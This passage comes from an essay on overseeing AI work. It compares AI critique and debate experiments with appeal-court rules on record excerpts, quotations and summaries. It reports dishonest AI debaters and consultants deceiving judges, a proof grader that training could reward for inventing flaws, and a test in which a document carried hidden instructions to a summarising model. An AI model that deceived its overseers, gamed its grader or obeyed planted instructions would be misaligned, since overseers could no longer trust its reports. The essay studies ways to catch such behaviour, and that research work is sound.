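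| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.9% | 7.5% | 13.0% | 10.7% | 33% |

Judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. The critics had usually made the same mistake, because they adopted the proposer's approach to the problem and checked the answer against it. Critics rarely invented flaws on the puzzles, where several worked examples quickly expose a false rule. A false account of what a program does is harder to spot unless the judge runs the program. With the weakest critic, a judge who believed every objection would have been wrong a third of the time.

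Objections become less trustworthy as the work improves. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates that 12.1% of a reviewer's rejections would fall on correct code if 30% of programs were defective, and 34.7% if 10% were. At the same error rates, about 85% of rejections would be mistaken if only 1% of programs were defective. A critic that is useful for today's models could therefore give the judge of a more reliable model mostly false alarms.

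These figures are for reviewers who had to supply an explanation and a fix. Reviewers asked only for a verdict raised fewer false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that models often reject correct code and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. This tradeoff is a problem for critique because a bare verdict gives the judge nothing to check. Asking for a second review doesn't remove most false alarms either. In the 2026 replication, it reversed only 28 of 167 mistaken rejections.

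Critiques improve with more context, so a critic can reduce the judge's reading only by doing more reading itself. *SWR-Bench* (2025) traces most false alarms in code review to missing context, such as a project's own conventions. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can search the whole project and run code. Those abilities led it to catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

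Training can encourage a grader to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. If a proof deserved zero, the grader could earn full reward by giving it zero for an error that did not exist. They added a second model to rate whether the alleged flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by that rating. The average rating of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model also supplied those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the grader learning to write critiques that model rates highly.

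### Many small flaws

True objections can also do harm. Suppose a critic lists 40 real flaws in the pump analysis. Thirty-nine are missing units or mislabelled charts, and one is the sensor gap. If the engineer has time to check eight and the list is in random order, she has a 20% chance of seeing the one that matters. If instead all 40 flaws are trivial and the analysis is sound, she may reject it because it looks careless.

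A critic that wins only by defeating the analysis has no reason to bury its best point among weaker ones. A critic is more likely to do so when it earns credit for every true flaw, can't tell which flaw is decisive, or wants the analysis to pass.

In the 2022 summary experiment, people criticised 78% of the model's summaries with its help and 54% without it. Most of the extra flaws they found were minor. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with help, but Saunders and colleagues could not tell how much of that drop was deserved.

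A related experiment suggests that a case against an answer can lose as much accuracy as it gains. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people judged answers from a model that was right on about 75% of the questions. Reading arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. When three quarters of the answers are correct, a loss of four percentage points on those cancels a gain of twelve on the rest.

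Trębacz and colleagues weigh these costs for each comment. If *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, its value is

*P* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of exposing a fault that would waste 60 minutes is worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. A comment that is 95% certain but would save only two minutes is worth about −9. By this measure, the critic should leave out most of the 39 small flaws. The weights depend on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a checker used in training than from one that reports to people.

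Ranking objections helps only if whoever ranks them can recognise which ones matter. *PRISM* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers of research papers. The most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of critical flaws, while individual people found 31%. Nearly all reviewers, human or AI, listed critical flaws before minor ones, which is encouraging, although the scores for ordering varied with the model and instructions used to grade them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared two research designs that differed by one planted flaw, and they favoured specific, conventional-looking detail even where it contained the flaw. A model ranking objections could be misled in the same way. It would be safer to order objections by their stated consequences and let the judge dismiss any that would not change the conclusion.

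**A cap** on the number of objections forces the critic to choose among them. Marro and colleagues let a critique succeed if it contains one material error, so extra complaints gain nothing, and their rules allow the judge to reject a critique that makes too many claims, though none did in their experiment. This approach works well for the pump analysis, which one sensor gap could defeat, but badly for an argument that can survive a few errors. To overturn the earlier list of 66 supporting papers out of 99, a critic would have to discredit 17, which a cap of eight would make impossible. The critic could instead claim that a random sample of the list contains many bad entries, which is a single objection the judge can check. A cap should apply only after several critics' lists have been merged, because SWR-Bench found that separate reviews catch different defects.

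**A reply from the author** is most useful when it concedes a point or supplies a test, and less useful when it only argues. In one debate that Elasky and colleagues ran, the critic traced a correct program but left out an instruction that updates a counter. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to find fault, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

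The same work gives an example of people having to check such claims without a filter. The software project curl stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. If each report takes ten minutes to check, that is more than three hours of checking for each real flaw.

A judge can settle some disputes by checking a small part of the work, without a test or a long reply. In a puzzle debate, the critic worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and still insisted on the 7 after the proposer quoted the row again. The judge could have settled the matter by looking at that row.

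## Record excerpts and verified quotations

The record of a long trial is too long for appeal judges to read in full, so someone has to choose which pages they see. American appeal courts leave most of that choice to the parties and let each side add what the other left out. Some AI debates work similarly. The debaters can read the whole source, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

### Who picks the pages

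Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, reproduced in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 30. Appendix to the Briefs*, requires the appellant to compile an appendix of extracts from the record. It must contain the decision under appeal, the relevant entries from the trial court's log of filings, the relevant parts of the pleadings and findings, and anything else the parties want the court to notice.

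The rule encourages the parties to agree on the contents. If they can't, the appellant has 14 days after the record is filed to tell the appellee which parts it will include and which issues it will raise. The appellee then has 14 days to name additional parts, and the appellant must include them. Suppose the infusion pump's manufacturer appeals and includes an engineer's testimony that the backup timer passed its tests. The patient's lawyers can add the page where the engineer admits that nobody tested the timer in the cold.

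This right could produce an appendix nearly as long as the record. To discourage that, the rule lets the appellant, who normally pays for the appendix, make the appellee advance the cost of any parts the appellant considers unnecessary. The court can also charge either side for including unnecessary pages. The parties have little reason to include pages just in case, because the judges can consult the whole record and rely on pages that neither side selected.

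Under the standard timetable, the parties choose extracts before they have seen each other's briefs. A court can instead defer the appendix until 21 days after the appellee files its brief, when both sides know which pages the arguments depend on. The appendix must mark omissions with asterisks, so the reader knows that something is missing, and show the trial transcript's original page numbers, which help her find it.

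The Ninth Circuit calls its version excerpts of record. According to a Ninth Circuit presentation for lawyers (2022), their purpose is to collect every part of the record useful for deciding the appeal, and nothing else. The appellant files the contested decisions and everything its opening brief cites, apart from pure background. The appellee files supplemental excerpts containing anything else its own brief mentions. Since December 2020, the court has also required a standard form of citation, in which "2-ER-145" means page 145 in volume 2 of the appellant's excerpts. A judge who doubts a sentence in the brief can go straight to the page it cites.

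### Judges need not hunt for truffles

Rule 28 requires an appellant's brief to cite the parts of the record that support its facts and arguments. Courts often explain this requirement by quoting the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Dunkel* (1991): "Judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs."

Dunkel had decided that income tax was voluntary, and a jury convicted him of tax evasion. On appeal, he raised an important objection in a single paragraph among many other arguments and gave no reasoning for it. The Seventh Circuit wrote that such a bare assertion does not normally preserve a claim. Dunkel still won a new trial because the government had not complained about the paragraph when his case was before the Supreme Court.

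The original line was about an argument hidden in a brief. Later courts applied it to evidence hidden in the record, and the Tenth Circuit quoted it in 2002 with "records" in place of "briefs". The Eighth Circuit cited it to support a similar rule that trial judges need not search a whole record for facts that might save a party's case.

The rule can be harsh, because a party with a good case can lose if her lawyer is careless. In the First Circuit's *Rodríguez-Machado v. Shinseki* (2012), a woman suing her former employer for age discrimination argued that the two sides disputed the facts, which would have entitled her to a trial. Her opening brief cited no specific part of the record to support her version. The judges said they would have to take her word for it or search the record themselves, and they saw no reason to do either. A few citations in her reply came too late, and the court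 dismissed the appeal. It explained that doing her lawyer's work would take time from litigants who had followed the rules. That explanation concerns judges' time and has no bearing on whether the employer discriminated against her.

Judges may still search the record themselves. In the Seventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Evans* (1997), counsel left out a trial court opinion showing that Evans had made a narrower argument in that court. The judges retrieved the opinion from the record because they consider reading the contested rulings essential to their preparation. They were therefore bound to notice that it was missing, but they would have been much less likely to notice the absence of a page of testimony that neither side mentioned.

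### Supplying the rest of a statement

An extract can be accurate and still mislead. Capra and Richter (2020) give the example of a murder defendant who tells the police that he bought the weapon but sold it before the murder. If the prosecution quotes only his admission that he bought it, a juror would assume that he also admitted owning it at the time of the murder.

Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, when one party at trial introduces part of a statement, its opponent can require the introduction of any other part, or a related statement, that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. This timing lets the jury hear the correction before a false impression has had days to settle.

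Until 2023, courts disagreed about whether a party could introduce the missing part of an excerpt if it was hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), in material for a committee on its own evidence rules, explains that some courts let a party present a misleading excerpt and then use the hearsay rule to keep out the correction. The amended text in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) lets the other party introduce the missing part over a hearsay objection. John Marshall Law School (2023) notes that the rule now also covers unrecorded speech and statements made through conduct or sign language.

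The opponent can use Rule 106 to add more of a statement only when fairness requires the addition. The opponent also has to know that the rest of the statement exists.

### What a certified quotation proves

In some AI debates, software compares each quotation with the source and highlights it for the judge if the words match. This stops debaters from passing off invented quotations as real, but it does not show that a passage is representative or means what the debater says it means.

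Suppose the pump manual reads: "The backup timer stops the pump if the sensor fails. This function is unavailable below 5°C." A debater can quote the first sentence and receive a certificate for it. The judge learns about the second sentence only if the opponent quotes it.

A genuine quotation can also support a bad inference. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which one question concerned an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writers on both sides quoted this line. One used it to show that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed, which was correct. The other argued that only bounty hunters would care about the condition of their captives. The story never mentions bounty hunters,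 but no quotation can show that a word is absent from a text. The best available reply was another passage, where the ship says its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers.

A debate could borrow from Rule 106 by letting the opponent extend any quotation by a sentence or two without using its own space. A dishonest debater might then bury a clear quotation in irrelevant text, so the judge would have to decide whether each extension was needed. Showing a fixed amount of surrounding text every time would be simpler. With 250 characters of context on each side, a 250-character quotation would become 750 characters, or only about 130 words. The added context would expose the temperature limit in the pump manual. It would not have helped in Ought's experiment with film reviews, where the decisive evidence was spread across a whole review.

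### Debates about hidden stories

The main test of certified quotations is an experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). People played all the roles in its central comparison. The 19 participants, most of them experienced student debaters, debated questions about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, or about 5,000 words. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Michael and colleagues left out questions that a reader could settle from one or two sentences, since a single quotation would have ended those debates.

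Only the debaters could read the story. Each first wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and debaters then took turns, and the judge could ask questions or demand evidence. Each debater had 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotation. A side panel displayed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, so the judge could see how they fitted together.

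After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who stops at once and calls the question 50–50 scores −1. One who ends at 80% scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong, before the charge for extra rounds. Judges therefore do best by reporting what they really believe, and by continuing only when they expect another round to improve their score by more than 0.05.

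For comparison, Michael and colleagues ran consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer was correct half the time. The consultant had twice the space per turn, so the judge could see as much text and quotation per round as in a debate. They also ran both formats with GPT-4, a leading model at the time, in place of the human experts.

| Format | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Quoted characters per round | Judge's average score |
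|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

If the two human formats were equally good, the ten-point difference between them would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That estimate treats the sessions as independent, although the same people took part repeatedly and some debates shared a story or a question. The team also introduced consultancy several months after the debates began, so the participants differed somewhat between the two formats.

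Judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average in human debates, or about 170 words, compared with 5.8% in consultancies, yet they did better in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can give some weight to a claim in a debate if the opponent has had a chance to refute it and hasn't. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to rely more on quotations. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

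GPT-4 was a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. These results are weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

### How the judges went wrong

Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time, but on average they would have scored better by declaring the question 50–50 at the start. Their average score was −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of that, and most of the loss came from judges who were confident and wrong.

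Debate reduced this problem but did not remove it. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right only 88% of the time. Under the scoring rule, a judge who is right 88% of the time averages −0.53 by reporting 88% and −0.81 by reporting 99%. If the hospital's engineer were as overconfident as these judges and approved pumps only when she was at least 95% sure, about one in eight of her approvals would be a mistake, when her stated confidence implies at most one in twenty.

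Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict. A debate could have several:

| Problem | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| Honest debater left important evidence unused | 46% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| Dishonest debater exploited a false intuition | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 21% |
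| Judge misread the question | 17% |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% |

There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so 46% means 11 debates. In those debates, the story contained evidence that could have helped the honest side, but the judge could not find it. An appeal judge could have gone back to the record, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Evans*. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to miss less evidence, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

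A judge who stops after one round has heard two opening statements, written independently, and no reply to either. Requiring a second round would be an easy fix. The table can't show how much it would help, because it covers only debates that judges decided incorrectly. Judges may also have stopped after one round in many debates they decided correctly.

The consultancies show what an opponent contributes. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Some judges got it by careful questioning, but they had to guess what the consultant was hiding. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing passage, much as an appellee adds pages to the appendix.

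### Why earlier debates did not help

Two earlier experiments used the same collection of stories and found no benefit from debate. In the first (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All could look at the whole story. Some also saw quotations that writers had selected for each answer, and others saw the quotations with a short argument for each side. Clicking a quotation took the worker to that passage in the story.

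Quotations made workers more accurate, but adding arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further. Workers were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them.

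Parrish and colleagues then added a round of replies, gave judges up to five minutes for each decision and let them abstain. After the replies, judges who saw arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Those who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure lowered the error rates to 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant.

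| | One turn | Two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Length of the debate | One argument each | One argument and one reply | Until the judge stops |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Story and quotations without arguments | Story and quotations without arguments | A single expert |

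Michael and colleagues offer several explanations for their better result. Their debaters always had to expect another round, in which the opponent could expose a lie. Their judges could ask for clarification. Because the judges could not skim the story, they also had to pay attention to the debate.

The last row of the table may matter just as much. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to quotations chosen by both sides, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two experts are better than one. Debate could do better in the second comparison because the judge sees both sides' evidence, even if the arguments contribute nothing. Michael and colleagues had no condition with both sides' quotations and no arguments, so they can't rule this out.

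*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) comes closer to separating the two effects. It compared debate with single consultancy and with double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants do not reply to each other.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
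| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing the other side accounted for nearly all of that gain on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Judges were about as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting both sides choose evidence, and that replies matter more when the question is hard.

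Judges may weigh evidence poorly even when both sides have a say in it. In the one-turn experiment, each additional quotation made workers 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points. Writers defending correct answers did not write significantly longer arguments than those defending incorrect ones, so length did not help identify the correct answer. A debate should therefore give each side the same number of quotations as well as the same number of characters, or a dishonest debater could gain an advantage by splitting one passage into several.

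Some evidence suggests that training debaters to be persuasive need not make judges less accurate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reports early experiments in which versions of Claude 2 learned to persuade a judge model, each with one long argument. The judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% even though the dishonest debater also became more persuasive.

The stories in these experiments are shorter than the material real oversight would involve. The pump's safety analysis, for example, is about 20 times as long. If a debate over it quoted as much text as the average human debate in 2023, the engineer would see less than 0.2% of the analysis. That may be plenty if the dispute is about one sensor gap and the attacker finds it, but it is probably far too little if the answer depends on a pattern across hundreds of test results.

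### Choosing among true claims

A debater can also select evidence to influence what the judge believes about something other than the question in dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame neglected maintenance can make only true claims and lead the judge to the correct verdict, that the bridge is unsafe, while choosing evidence that points to neglect.

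Suppose the bridge has 40 serious cracks, any one of which proves it is unsafe. A design fault caused 30 of them and neglect caused the other 10. A debater who picks a crack at random will show one caused by neglect a quarter of the time. A debater who wants to blame the maintenance crew can pick such a crack every time, and a certified quotation from the inspection report will confirm that it exists.

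An opponent offers less protection here than in a dispute over the verdict. In the story experiment, the honest debater had a reason to correct a misleading quotation, because the correction could win the debate. In the bridge debate, showing that most of the cracks came from a design fault would not win for either side, so an opponent with only 250 characters of quotation would do better to use them on something else.

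The paper proposes a partial remedy for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for noisy judgement, in which the defender states probabilities. The opponent could also challenge a run of recent probabilities whose errors are biased in one direction on average. Checking 100 rounds together can expose a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest that checking one round can expose. In the paper's proof, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a large enough persistent bias wins less than 1% of the time. The judge must do more work, comparing a whole run of claims with human answers.

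This check does not work directly on quotations, because a true quotation contains no error to measure. The judge could instead ask for passages that neither debater chose. Suppose a debater quotes three failed tests from a file of 100, and the engineer has software draw 20 tests at random. If half the tests failed, she should see about ten failures. If only those three failed, she has a 51% chance of seeing none and is very unlikely to see more than two. She can read 20 results quickly and use them to estimate how common failures are, which she can't do from the debaters' quotations.

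## Summaries written by the parties or by a third reader

A summary can describe a pattern too large to quote, because it replaces the source's words, while an excerpt keeps them. If a file holds the results of 100 tests on a pump, an engineer needs a few minutes to read 20 of them. The sentence "three of the pump's 100 tests failed, all of them in the cold" takes a few seconds to read and covers the whole file.

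Paraphrasing also makes a summary harder to check, because software can verify a quotation by matching it against the source but can't verify a paraphrase that way. "A backup timer protects against sensor failure" summarises most of what the pump manual says about the timer, but it omits the 5°C limit, which could mislead a hospital that uses its pumps in unheated ambulances. Someone has to read the manual and decide whether the missing limit matters.

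That person needs access to the source, enough time and a reason to look. Who has all three depends on who wrote the summary. Each side can summarise its own case, a neutral reader can summarise both, or the sides can agree on one text and list what they still dispute.

### When a summary replaces the source

American trial courts distinguish summaries that stand in for documents from those that only help explain the evidence. Two of the Federal Rules of Evidence have made this distinction explicit since December 2024. Under Rule 1006, a judge may admit a summary, chart or calculation as evidence of what documents contain if they are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court.

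The jury might never see the documents behind a summary, but the party offering it must let the other parties examine or copy them at a reasonable time and place. The committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* adds that the trial judge must give those parties a fair opportunity to evaluate the summary. The judge may exclude a summary that is inaccurate or argumentative.

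Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers illustrative aids, such as a diagram that a lawyer shows while a witness explains the pump. An aid is not evidence and normally stays out of the jury room. According to the note to *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, jurors left alone with an aid might misread it or give too much weight to the witness who used it.

Opponents have less protection against a misleading aid than against a misleading Rule 1006 summary. The drafting committee first proposed that parties give advance notice of their aids. It dropped this requirement after most practising lawyers who commented criticised the proposal, mainly for that requirement (report to the Judicial Conference, 2023). Trial judges can still require notice. If they don't, the other side may not see a complicated chart until the jury does.

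The Ninth Circuit's *3.17 Charts and Summaries Admitted into Evidence* (2018), a model jury instruction, tells jurors to give a summary only as much weight as the material behind it deserves. This is hard for a juror who has seen only the summary, and she has to rely on the opposing party to have checked it.

An engineer who approves a pump after reading only a summary is in the same position, so the opposing debater needs the full record and time to check the summary against it. If the engineer uses the summary only to choose which pages to read, its errors matter less, though she could still miss a page it doesn't mention.

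### Each side summarises its own case

In an appeal, each side describes the case in its own brief. *Rule 28*, as reproduced by Justia, requires the appellant to include a concise statement of the case, with references to the record, and an accurate summary of the argument. The appellee can omit its own statement unless it is dissatisfied with the appellant's. The appellee therefore checks the appellant's statement first, and the judges can follow its references to the record.

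Letting the parties write the summaries favours the better writer, as a length limit did in the earlier three-point example. It also lets each party choose what to leave out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested how far AI models slant a summary when they write it for one side.

The study used 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, wrote separate summaries of every judgment with no assigned role, as a judge, and as a lawyer for each side. The models were instructed to give arguments supporting the client and rebut likely counterarguments when acting as defence attorney, but to consider facts pointing both ways when acting as prosecutor, as Swiss law requires.

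Other models then listed the facts in each judgment, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defence, and checked which ones each summary included. The score is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones. For example, a summary with 12 of 20 favourable facts and 10 of 20 unfavourable ones scores 60% − 50% = 10 points. Cho and colleagues scored the court's legal reasoning in the same way. Two models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, produced these average scores for the criminal cases:

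| Summary written as | Facts (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney | +1.2, +4.1 | −2.5, −3.6 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1, +1.9 | −9.3, −10.5 |
| Judge | +2.6, +3.0 | −7.1, −9.7 |
| No role | +4.7, +4.8 | −4.4, −6.1 |

On facts, the defence summaries favoured the defence by only one or two points more than the prosecution summaries did, while the gap on reasoning was about seven points. Scores varied by one to eight points across combinations of models, so the gap on facts could easily be noise. The facts in summaries written without a role favoured the defence at least as heavily as those in the defence summaries. In private disputes, the two scoring models gave conflicting results on whether the plaintiff's summaries favoured the plaintiff at all.

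Human readers noticed a much larger slant than the scores showed. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the judgments, five of them criminal. They rated all of o1's defence summaries as favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The sample is tiny, but the difference is plausibly due to the scores measuring only whether a fact appears, and not its position, its emphasis or the argument around it. The instructions for the defence summaries called for advocacy, so a summary could include the damaging facts and still argue against them. A checklist of included facts would therefore miss much of the slant in a debater's summary.

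### A neutral reader summarises both sides

Appeal judges also get summaries from readers who work for the court. Georgetown Law's *The Bench Memorandum* (2018) describes a bench memorandum as a law clerk's objective review of both sides, which a judge uses to prepare for oral argument. A full memo covers the issues, the history of the case, the facts and the standard of review, and then the clerk's analysis and recommendations. Georgetown Law's *The Appellate Court Bench Memorandum* (2019) quotes a warning that a memo can be so thorough that the judge would have done better to read the briefs and the record.

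In *Peek Behind the Curtain*, Judge Callahan of the Ninth Circuit describes relying on four clerks to read the briefs, examine the record and write these memos. The court's active judges hear an average of 35 days of oral argument a year. Clerks also verify the citations in the briefs (Sheppard, *The “Write” Way*, 2008), so a good memo can correct a party's summary as well as shorten it.

The judge can check the memo against the briefs and the record, but the parties normally can't, because the memo stays inside the court. If a clerk overlooks the 5°C limit, the mistake may reach the judge without anyone who knows the case noticing. A memo that ends in a recommendation also gives the judge an answer before she has formed her own view.

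A summariser with no stake in the outcome can still change the decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), using 300 sections of company filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged the company's prospects as good, neutral or bad, once from the full text and once from the summary.

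Since a model may change its mind without any summary, Lee and colleagues also had the judges reread the full text. The table shows how often the decision changed:

| What the judge read the second time | Company filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary told to keep qualifications and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
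| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| The better-supported of two models' summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The summaries of filings tended to keep the headline results and drop the facts needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the ordinary summaries. When Lee and colleagues took summaries that had changed the decision and added the missing context back, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16% to 19%, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

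In the method in the last row, two models each write a summary, with instructions to keep qualifications. An AI agent finds points on which the summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant passages and chooses the summary that the source supports better. In early trials, letting the agent rewrite the summaries made the results worse, because its edits tended to break up context that the summaries had preserved. The method clearly beat the ordinary summary, but its lead over a single summary written with the same instructions could be due to chance.

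Even summaries with 40 bullet points changed the judge's decisions much more often than rereading did. On about a quarter of the documents, the decision also depended on which of four summarisers wrote the summary, so the choice of summariser can influence the outcome.

A decision that changes when the judge reads a summary may be a better one, because the judge may have been wrong after reading the full text. Lee and colleagues tested this with a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Its forecasts tracked actual returns 8.3% better with the agent-selected summaries than with the original documents, and about 12% worse with ordinary summaries. Summarising can therefore improve a decision, presumably by removing distractions. But these tests involved no debates, and the judges were small AI models. A debate transcript might lose more when summarised, since a concession on page 40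 and its qualification on page 110 are the kind of context that the ordinary summaries dropped.

### Summaries of summaries

A record too long for one summary needs several layers of summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a model to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People who had not read the book could judge each summary by comparing it with the text it was based on.

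The pump record has 250,000 words. If each layer cuts the text to a fifth, four layers reduce it to 50,000, then 10,000, 2,000 and finally 400 words, which the engineer can read in under two minutes. Suppose that each layer keeps the decisive detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The detail then reaches her with probability

0.9⁴ = 0.656,

or about 66%. For a 95% chance, each layer would have to keep the detail almost 99% of the time.

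The result is worse when the conclusion depends on two details. The engineer needs to learn both that a backup timer exists and that it doesn't work in the cold. If each detail survives in the summary independently of the other, she gets both 43% of the time and neither 12% of the time. In the remaining 45%, she gets only one, and half of those times she learns about the timer but not that it fails in the cold.

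Real losses are unlikely to be independent. A summariser that gives little weight to temperature limits will probably drop this one wherever it appears, so repeating the process with the same model won't help much. Giving the summariser at every layer a list of the disputed claims should help, because a sentence about 5°C looks minor in a chapter on batteries but not in an argument about cold-weather failures. Carrying each summary sentence's page references up through the layers would also help, because a reader could then go straight to the source instead of searching every layer.

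### Rewarding accuracy

Checking catches errors after someone has written them, but a reward for accuracy could also discourage writers from making them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes such a reward for web pages that an AI system combines into one answer. The system judges each page on claims taken from the other pages, so an author can't choose the claims that determine the page's score. It then leaves out low-scoring pages and writes the answer from the rest.

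The score measures how often two sources take the same position on the same claim, minus how often their positions match on different claims. The subtraction removes the benefit of agreeing with everything. If π is the share of claims that are true, and both sources take a position on every claim, the expected score from comparing them is

2π(1 − π)*η*₁*η*₂.

Here *η* is the probability that a source supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. Suppose half the claims are true, and two careful sources each support 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Each has *η* = 0.8 and an expected score of 0.32. A source that supports every claim has *η* = 0 and an expected score of zero.

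In the main experiments, most of the documents for a question were reliable, but one contained a plausible falsehood and another contained hidden instructions to the summarising model. Filtering raised the share of correct answers from 25.1% to 72.3% on one set of questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on another. Keeping only the claims that most documents supported gave less than 39% correct answers on either set.

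The method doesn't work for two opposed debaters. Suppose the honest debater has *η* = 0.8 and the dishonest one reverses every position, which gives *η* = −0.8. Each is scored only against the other, so both have an expected score of −0.32, and the judge can't tell from the scores which one is lying. Jiang and colleagues' proof assumes that the other sources are informative on average, which rules out this case. The method might work better for scoring several neutral summarisers against one another, although a blind spot shared by several models would raise their scores.

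With only two sides, a penalty for proven errors is simpler. Suppose a false sentence in a party's summary earns that party one point if nobody exposes it. If the opponent exposes it 80% of the time, any penalty above a quarter of a point makes the lie lose points on average. If the engineer instead checks five of 40 sentences at random, she finds it only 12.5% of the time, and the penalty has to exceed seven points. Penalties can therefore be much milder when an opponent who has read the record checks the summary, which matters because honest debaters will sometimes make mistakes too.

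### One text, with its disputes marked

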